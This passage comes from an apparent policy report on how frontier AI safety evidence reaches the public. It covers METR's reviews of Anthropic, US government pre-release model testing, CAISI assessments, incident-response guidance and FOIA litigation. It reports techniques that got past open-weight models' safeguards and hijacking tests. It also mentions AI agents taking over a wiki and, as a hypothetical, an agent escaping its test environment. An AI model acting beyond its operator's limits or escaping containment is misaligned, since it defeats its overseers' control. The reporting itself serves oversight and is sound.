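METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It also included the remark that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

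The public statement that the figure was "less than two" was true, but the figure was only 0.03 below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. That is hard to dispute, because a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3.

A doubling matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. According to Cotra's summary, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. That week,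 as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

METR had also objected to the previous risk report, finding in May that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its own research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. Without an outside reviewer, readers would have seen only the conclusion and a summary of the survey.

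### Anthropic's figures for AI-led research

Anthropic has also proposed measures that companies could publish regularly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

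Anthropic got this figure by having its own models rate the work. This is a practical way to rate a huge number of tasks, but it means Claude judged how much Claude had led. Outsiders can't see the tasks or the ratings, and people could reasonably disagree about who "led" a piece of work if an engineer chose the question and Claude did everything else. If Anthropic keeps its method the same, the rise since February is probably more informative than the 26%, because a consistently generous judge would inflate both February's figure and the current one. Comparing Anthropic with another company would require the same judge and the same definition of "led".

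Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators check such figures. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The computing-power figures are among those METR has not verified, because Anthropic dropped the check.

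Figures for code are easier to collect but also easier to misread. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the August risk report's statement that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that such output doesn't translate directly into faster research. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the other half still takes as long as before, so the researcher finishes projects at most twice as fast, however much code Claude writes.

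Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from METR's overall figure to how much faster the researchers must be working. Suppose training computation and better algorithms each used to supply half of progress. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

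Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of the improvement, or four to nine times. Cotra uses a figure of about ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when people work faster.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement adds some support to both estimates, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Cotra's answer depends heavily on her assumptions. Outsiders can redo her calculation with different assumptions, which they can't do for the 80% figure.

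### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss curves

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, called perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Each time the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of text), it assigns some probability p to the word that follows. The average of −ln p over a long text is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4.

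Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to pass each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He admitted that the figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

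Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He noted that companies rarely share this kind of data. The exchange looks a little like the chain of disclosure that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, in which one company's openness makes another's silence more noticeable.

Kaplan nevertheless argued against using loss alone as a limit. Companies measure it after the first stage of training, so it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. A Japanese news site gives his figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026):

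| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores well below o3. Kaplan also objects that companies can change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, and that a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

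Outsiders can check very little of either curve. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare how steeply the curves fall but not how high they are. Readers also cannot recalculate any of the points, because they lack the test material and the model as it was before its later training. A loss curve could still fill part of the gap that system cards leave. A company knows a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, so if it kept its curve up to date, the public would see an advance well before the release.

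### Whether companies should report on internal use

Six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing evidence and not just conclusions. She says companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Publishing evidence would also let independent scientists help set standards. They have less to gain than employees do from going faster, and a catastrophe would harm them just as much. She also argues that if an evaluator like her own employer publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was rigorous or friendly.

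McCandlish objects that details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could show other labs how to do the same. This argument is serious even for someone who cares only about safety, because faster rivals would leave everyone less time to prepare. It also conflicts with Cotra's first point, since a description detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety method may be detailed enough to copy other things.

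The objection that disclosure helps rivals is much stronger for some facts than for others. An estimate of algorithmic progress, or an explanation of which bottleneck turned out not to matter, could save a rival months of work. The date staff first used a model, or a timely report that agents had broken into a wiki, would save it almost no time. Anthropic also allowed METR to publish its headline conclusion, which may itself encourage competitors. Companies could routinely publish dates and incidents without giving rivals much they could use.

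Companies may also be punished for candor. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which makes it look worse than a company that had the same problem and said nothing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought moderately better of the company because it had revealed so much that it didn't have to, assuming it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Some readers, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers will judge such disclosures more harshly.

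More data might not settle the largest question, which is whether AI-driven research will speed up or level off. CSET reports that experts disagree about this and could interpret the same new evidence differently because they start from different assumptions. CSET still favors better access to indicators because the existing ones are insufficient.

The most radical proposal would address the competitive objection to openness by ending the competition. In *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to regulate AI development jointly and to let everyone see nearly all AI research, including training code and model designs. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this as essentially an arms control deal. It depends on an agreement that doesn't exist, and a company that opened its research on those terms today would be giving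 it to its rivals.

A more modest option is to show the evidence to people who can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz accepts that METR's report would not have been available at all without some redactions, and he supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Lawmakers could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports the estimate, though the public would still learn only what lawmakers decided to release.

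## How the US government reviews models, and what it makes public

Federal officials often see more than an outside evaluator such as METR, which sees what a company agrees to show it. Developers give officials models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and officials can test those models before release, in classified facilities if necessary. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. The Treasury and the security agencies have designed a separate review under Executive Order 14409, which concerns only how well models can hack. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and the first testing agreements, from 2024, didn't either.

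### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026, to design the review. They are the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They must also consult the Commerce Department.

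The review starts with a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies develop the tests and choose a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The public knows neither the tests nor the threshold. Biden's 2023 order used a public threshold for training computation, so anyone who could roughly estimate how much computation a model's training used could work out whether its developer had to report. Outsiders can't make a similar estimate with a secret test, although testing hacking skill directly makes more sense than relying on computation, which is a crude guide to it.

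The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House post held by Sean Cairncross), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Nobody has to announce that a model has passed the threshold, or that the NSA tested one and found it fell short.

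Developers take part through a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives this wording from the order. Many reports instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* refers to the models' "wider release", and 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, also counts back from public release.

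The difference matters when a company releases a model in stages. If partners get a model three weeks before everyone else, the government could have it 51 days before the public does. A good deal of internal use can still happen before the window opens. If the order had existed when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners on April 7, a 30-day window would have opened on March 8, when employees had already been using the model for twelve days.

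Officials also help the developer choose the trusted partners, to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. Under another part of the order, CISA must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A small utility could therefore use a model before most people have heard of it.

Access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. The order lists them next to protections for intellectual property and against insider threats, which suggests they are mainly meant to stop officials from leaking a company's model or trade secrets. The order leaves open whether a developer may publish what the government found about its model, and whether officials may publish a summary that reveals no secrets.

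Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It gives the government no new power to block a release, but section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used such an authority against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Under section 5, the order also gives nobody a right they could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it over a review that ran past 30 days, and a citizen couldn't use it to demand the results.

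An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that often opposes the administration, Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation. The center also asks what happens if the 30 days run out and officials still disagree with the developer about the danger. Formally, the developer can go ahead, but it would know that the government had other ways to punish it.

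None of these steps ends in a public report, but the order doesn't forbid one, so officials can decide how much to publish.

### What CAISI gets from five developers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

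NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI can test the five developers' models before and after release and do joint research with them. Developers "frequently" supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testers need these versions because a model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and someone who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards can use its full abilities. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce.

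NIST also said that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on models that had not yet been released. But NIST's public list of the center's news and publications includes only a few reports on particular models from before June 2026. They cover DeepSeek V4 Pro, several older DeepSeek models, and a joint test with AISI from the Biden years. In November 2025 CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published its findings online. Apart from the work with AISI, all of these reports are about Chinese models.

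Nearly everything CAISI had learned about American models therefore stayed with the government and the developers, even before CAISI was told to stop publishing. Developers disclosed a little of it and chose what to include. Anthropic, for example, used government testers' results in its own risk assessment.

### The June instruction

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the Journal's account, saying only that many agencies were helping to carry out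 the president's AI agenda.

The Journal's sources suggested two motives, and both could be right. Officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, which might be a reason to say less about them. Officials also disagreed over who should have authority. Some thought the order gave CAISI's job to a new group, and the Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

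Five months later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries the story. Taken literally, the statement is wrong, because the center had published several documents since June and has published another since the story appeared:

| Date in 2026 | What CAISI published |
|---|---|
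| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| July 23, updated August 12 | Assessment, with AISI, of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 |
| September 17 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| October | Voluntary practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do a task |

The last of these, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment until February 22, 2027. It was the newest item on NIST's list in early December.

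Two kinds of information are missing from the center's publications since June. The clearer gap is that CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model. This may not be much of a change, since it hadn't published one in the preceding months either. Officials may have stopped reports that were about to appear, or they may have made their usual practice a rule, and it's impossible to tell which from the list of publications.

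CAISI also seems to have stopped publishing findings about censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, a task the 2025 action plan gave it. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about reports that this work had ended (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Khanna relied on press reports for both points, but the GLM-5.2 assessment supports the first, since it has sections on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards but none on censorship.

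It is unclear why reports on Chinese models kept appearing. The instruction may never have applied to them, or officials may have lifted it or made exceptions. The first assessment came out less than six weeks after the Journal's story, while the agencies were still working on the framework.

The Associated Press may have meant something narrower. Later in the story, it reports that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" performed, which fits the evidence much better. No model assessment has appeared since September 17. But NIST's list also has no model report between Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, so a gap of eleven weeks doesn't show that officials have ordered another halt.

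The center has had other troubles that could slow its publications. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director left after four days in April, the next resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

### What a published assessment contains

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much the public can learn when the center does publish. CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own rented servers, so Z.ai couldn't give it a specially prepared version. CAISI then repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got the same results, which makes it unlikely that it had set the model up badly. An appendix describes each benchmark, including whether it is public.

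CAISI combines the results into a single ability score. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model scoring 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software when CAISI didn't say the purpose was malicious. CAISI notes that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals anyway.

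To put GLM-5.2 in context, CAISI also published scores for American models. Here are three of the benchmarks, with scores out of 100:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known flaws in a browser component | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

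CAISI ran these American models with their outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off, so the table is a government measurement of what the models can do. It was published five weeks after the reported halt and includes Mythos Preview, which the public has never been able to use. Mythos Preview was clearly the best at exploiting the browser flaws. GPT-5.5 scored higher on the puzzles, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

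CAISI also tested GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus with their safeguards on. The American models answered fewer sensitive biology questions than GLM-5.2 did and resisted automated hijacking attempts for longer. CAISI therefore still publishes some findings on American models despite the halt, but only when it needs something to compare a Chinese model with.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is shorter and covers only hacking. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. The assessment came out between those dates, when it could still help people prepare. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models got to step 28.5 on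 average, and two of them finished the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. The assessment doesn't name them.

GLM-5.2 scores 24% on the browser test in this assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's earlier one, and the two institutes don't explain the difference. A different test setup could easily account for it. Because the benchmark is public and anyone can download GLM-5.2, an outsider with enough computing power could investigate. Nobody outside government and the companies could run the same check on an American model with its safeguards off.

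The public has two independent accounts of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by researchers at Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for controls on Chinese AI, so readers have reason to want a second opinion. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier and judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The public usually has no such report to compare with Anthropic's claims about its own models.

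The US government publishes much less about closed American models than about open-weight models, which is roughly the reverse of what the public needs. Outsiders can test open-weight models without permission, so a government report on one mostly saves them time and money. They depend much more on the government for information about closed American models, because they will never see the versions without safeguards.

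### Two restricted releases in June 2026

The government has tested models and also restricted who could use them. It imposed such restrictions twice in June 2026, before the review under Executive Order 14409 existed.

The first case is the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the June 12 directive under its powers to control exports of sensitive technology, not under the new order, which gives Commerce only an advisory role. Four days later, the Brennan Center wrote that the bureau had apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards. As noted earlier, Anthropic disputes how much danger Amazon's method added.

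This disagreement is hard for an outsider to settle. If a technique gets a model to reveal a flaw, the danger depends on whether older models, ordinary software tools or a competent engineer would have found the flaw anyway. CAISI could answer that by running the same tests on several models, as it did for GLM-5.2. It examined Anthropic's safeguards before the controls ended, but readers know its opinion only from Anthropic's blog post.

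The second case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to 高, OpenAI limited the model's first release at the end of June to a small number of trusted partners because the government asked it to, and officials had to approve each partner. The White House said it neither approved nor disapproved the general release in July. That can be literally true, since approving individual customers isn't the same as approving a general release. But if officials had to approve each customer, it is hard to say OpenAI was free to choose them.

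| Decision | Who made it | Stated ground | What the public could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Bureau of Industry and Security | National security, under export-control law | That the directive existed, but not the evidence of danger |
| Cut off everyone else as well | Anthropic | It couldn't check users' nationality in real time | That the service was down |
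| End the controls, June 30 | Commerce Department, after CAISI's tests | Better safeguards, and Anthropic's agreement to report malicious activity | How Fable 5 behaved after it returned, but not CAISI's data |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, late June | OpenAI, at the government's request | Not given in detail | That most customers couldn't use it, but not how officials chose the partners |
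| Release GPT-5.6 generally, July | OpenAI, after talks with the government | The White House said the decision was not its own | How the released version behaved, but not the results of any government test |

The last column shows a fairly consistent pattern. People could see the effects of each decision almost at once, because a product disappeared or came back, but they couldn't see the test results that would show whether the decision was good. For example, people can't tell from the public evidence whether the government prevented serious attacks when it shut down Fable 5, or took away a useful product for nearly three weeks because of a minor flaw.

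The cases also show that the order's clause on licensing settles little. 高 quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, who calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

### The framework finished in August

The agencies' 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details about its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, visited the White House to go through it.

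The White House confirmed that it would give the details only to the companies that attended. The word "final" may have been premature, because people at the meeting were still discussing whether they needed another one. Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together, with no single official or department in charge.

The most important detail to become public is that the policy reportedly won't apply to open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attribute this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. 高 reports much the same from two people at the meeting, who said the exemption was for the time being. Without the document, outsiders can't check how broad the exemption is or why the government made it.

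The published order doesn't exempt open-weight models. Under section 3, whether a model is covered depends on what it can do, not on how its developer distributes it. A practical argument for an exemption is that the US government can't expect a Chinese company to hand over a model a month early, but American developers of open-weight models could provide early access as easily as OpenAI. Reviewing their models before release arguably matters more, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

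The exemption was soon tested when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 ten days after the White House meeting. Fasano and colleagues found that the model, like Mythos Preview, could build complete software exploits on its own, which is the kind of ability the order was meant to address. CAISI filled some of the gap by testing the model after its release and publishing its findings.

By October 13 the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several things outsiders don't know about it, including which models it covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which is difficult to judge without the text. "Licensing" is too strong if developers can release a model after 30 days whatever the officials think, but about right if release depends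 on fixing what officials find, even if the document calls the process voluntary.

A lawsuit now seeks the framework's release. Publication would answer questions about the rules, but the public would also need the test results to learn how any particular model had done.

### Whether American agencies test first

The question about foreign governments matters most for AISI, which publishes more about the models it tests than CAISI does. The administration has reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before AISI gets them. The wording of any such request is not public, and it is unclear whether the request is a condition of the framework or a separate, informal demand.

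The executive order doesn't mention foreign testers, but it could still reduce the time Britain's AISI has to test a model before its public release. That depends on whether officials count AISI among the "other trusted partners". If they do, a developer that follows the 30-day schedule would give the model to US agencies first and to AISI afterwards, leaving AISI less time unless the developer delayed the release. If they don't, the order doesn't limit when a company may share its model with AISI.

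The two governments are still working together. They tested Kimi K3 jointly in July and updated the results in August, after the framework was finished. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, and neither government had to wait for an American company's permission, so the joint test is weak evidence of what will happen with the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

A short delay might do no harm if American testers shared what they found with AISI or published it themselves. If they did neither, the delay would mainly leave less time for AISI, one of the few public bodies that regularly report on closed models.

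### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

In October 2026 Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The White House mentioned it in a statement to the Associated Press, along with a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, but did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people expect this to bring CAISI more influence and money, while others fear that politics will affect its findings.

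The task force has reportedly asked developers to tell it about incidents involving their models. The terms of the request are not public, so outsiders don't know which incidents it covers, how quickly developers should report them, or whether the task force would release anything. The administration has published more general guidance in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten practices for developers that train or test AI agents. Townsend (2026) notes in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all ten are voluntary.

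The agencies define an incident as a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's explicit or implied limits. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The agencies treat cases in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving as a different kind of problem, because someone did instruct the agent. They also define a near miss as a case in which an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but didn't happen.

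These definitions are broad enough to cover much of what the public now learns late or never learns. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki in the spring, which would have met the definition if nobody had told them to do it. An agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside the company's network could also count, and outsiders would have no other way to find out about it.

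The five stages in the guidance are preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Reporting consists of coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government, and sharing information publicly. This federal guidance therefore recommends public disclosure of incidents, while the executive order makes no such recommendation for test results. A company breaks no rule if it ignores the guidance and tells only the government, or nobody.

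NIST began working on the subject before the task force existed. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November 2, announced that the findings had been published and listed sharing information about incidents among the areas that still need work.

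## Records requests, company filings, leaks and outside tests

Federal law doesn't make AI companies tell the public how safe their models are, but some facts come out in other ways. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. A company that sells shares to the public has to warn investors about its risks. Lawsuits force companies to hand over documents, insiders talk to reporters, and researchers test models on sale.

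### How a records request works

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 business days to answer. Someone with a "compelling need" can ask for faster treatment, and the agency has ten days to decide whether to grant it. The agency must release everything the law doesn't exempt, including the non-exempt parts of a document if it can reasonably separate them from the rest.

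Four of the nine exemptions matter most for AI. Exemption 1 protects information properly classified for national security. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes confidential. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency got from an outside source, such as a company. Exemption 5 covers privileged papers, including lawyers' advice and internal discussions before a decision. The protection for these discussions is meant to let officials argue frankly before they settle on a policy, so it doesn't usually cover the policy itself.

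If an agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can sue. The agency then usually has to provide a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. A judge can order the agency to release records it has no right to withhold.

FOIA applies to agencies' records but not to companies' own files. A request to CAISI could in principle produce a report on an American model, but CAISI would probably remove anything the developer had supplied in confidence. If a company has told no federal agency about a model, the agencies will have no records of it to release.

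Agencies are also slow to answer records requests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the government's backlog of requests reached a record high in fiscal year 2025 and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. At that pace, someone who asked about Claude Fable 5 the day it was released would have got an answer in late November, almost three months after Anthropic released the next version.

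### The lawsuit over the White House framework

The best test of FOIA so far concerns the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. On August 3, 2026, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished. It is unclassified, but the official said of such documents in general that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Four days later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, and two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority behind it. It also asked for the terms, companies and legal authority of GOLD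 EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate fixes for software flaws.

The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer the request for faster treatment within the ten-day deadline. The science office said Protect Democracy had to deliver its request another way. On September 1, the group sued all four agencies in federal court in Washington.

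Protect Democracy said in its *Complaint* (2026) that it was not seeking the classified benchmarks or the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The group argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the executive order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. It also argued that the records would lose their value if they came late. New models were already going through the review, and Congress had to decide by September 30 whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depended on. The group asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30.

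Protect Democracy openly opposes the administration and, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), accuses it of retaliating against AI companies. Readers may discount the group's view of officials' motives, but anyone can check the dates in the group's court papers.

Within two weeks of the lawsuit, the science office released the first records, 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked or grayed out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted images of them on September 15 in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He learned almost nothing from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussion. Protect Democracy's lawyer told him she expected the two sides to agree on a schedule for further releases "very soon".

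The parties reached an agreement in September. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying "trusted partners" (the customers who get models early), and the legal authority for both programs.

On October 30, the cyber director's office answered for all four defendants. They had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records:

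| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The public still learned some new facts from this refusal. The framework is seven pages long. Officials were clearing trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before the date on the framework. That was also a day before CNBC reported that OpenAI would limit its new models to such partners. The only legal authority the government cited for the programs was a draft order from nine days before Trump signed the final one. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

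The case for keeping the trusted partners secret looks stronger than the case for withholding all seven pages of the framework. The government says it derived the partners from confidential customer lists, which companies would reasonably want to keep from competitors. But Exemption 1 covers only classified information, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later, which the rules sometimes allow even after a request has arrived.

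Exemption 5 also doesn't easily cover a finished policy that companies have discussed with officials. But the government is also claiming the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed a separate request for the framework. Hammond argues in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the cyber director's office and the agencies involved have no executive privilege. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

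If Protect Democracy wins, the public will learn the rules of the review and perhaps who got early access. It won't learn how any model did in the tests, because the group didn't ask for the results.

### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public usually has to register them first on Form S-1, which describes the company's business, finances and main risks. Investors can sue if the form misstates a material fact or leaves out one that the rules require. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts decide whether a possible future event is material by weighing both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

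A company therefore has a stronger reason to be careful in an S-1 than in a system card. It can choose which topics a system card covers, and a customer who feels misled may have no easy way to get money back.

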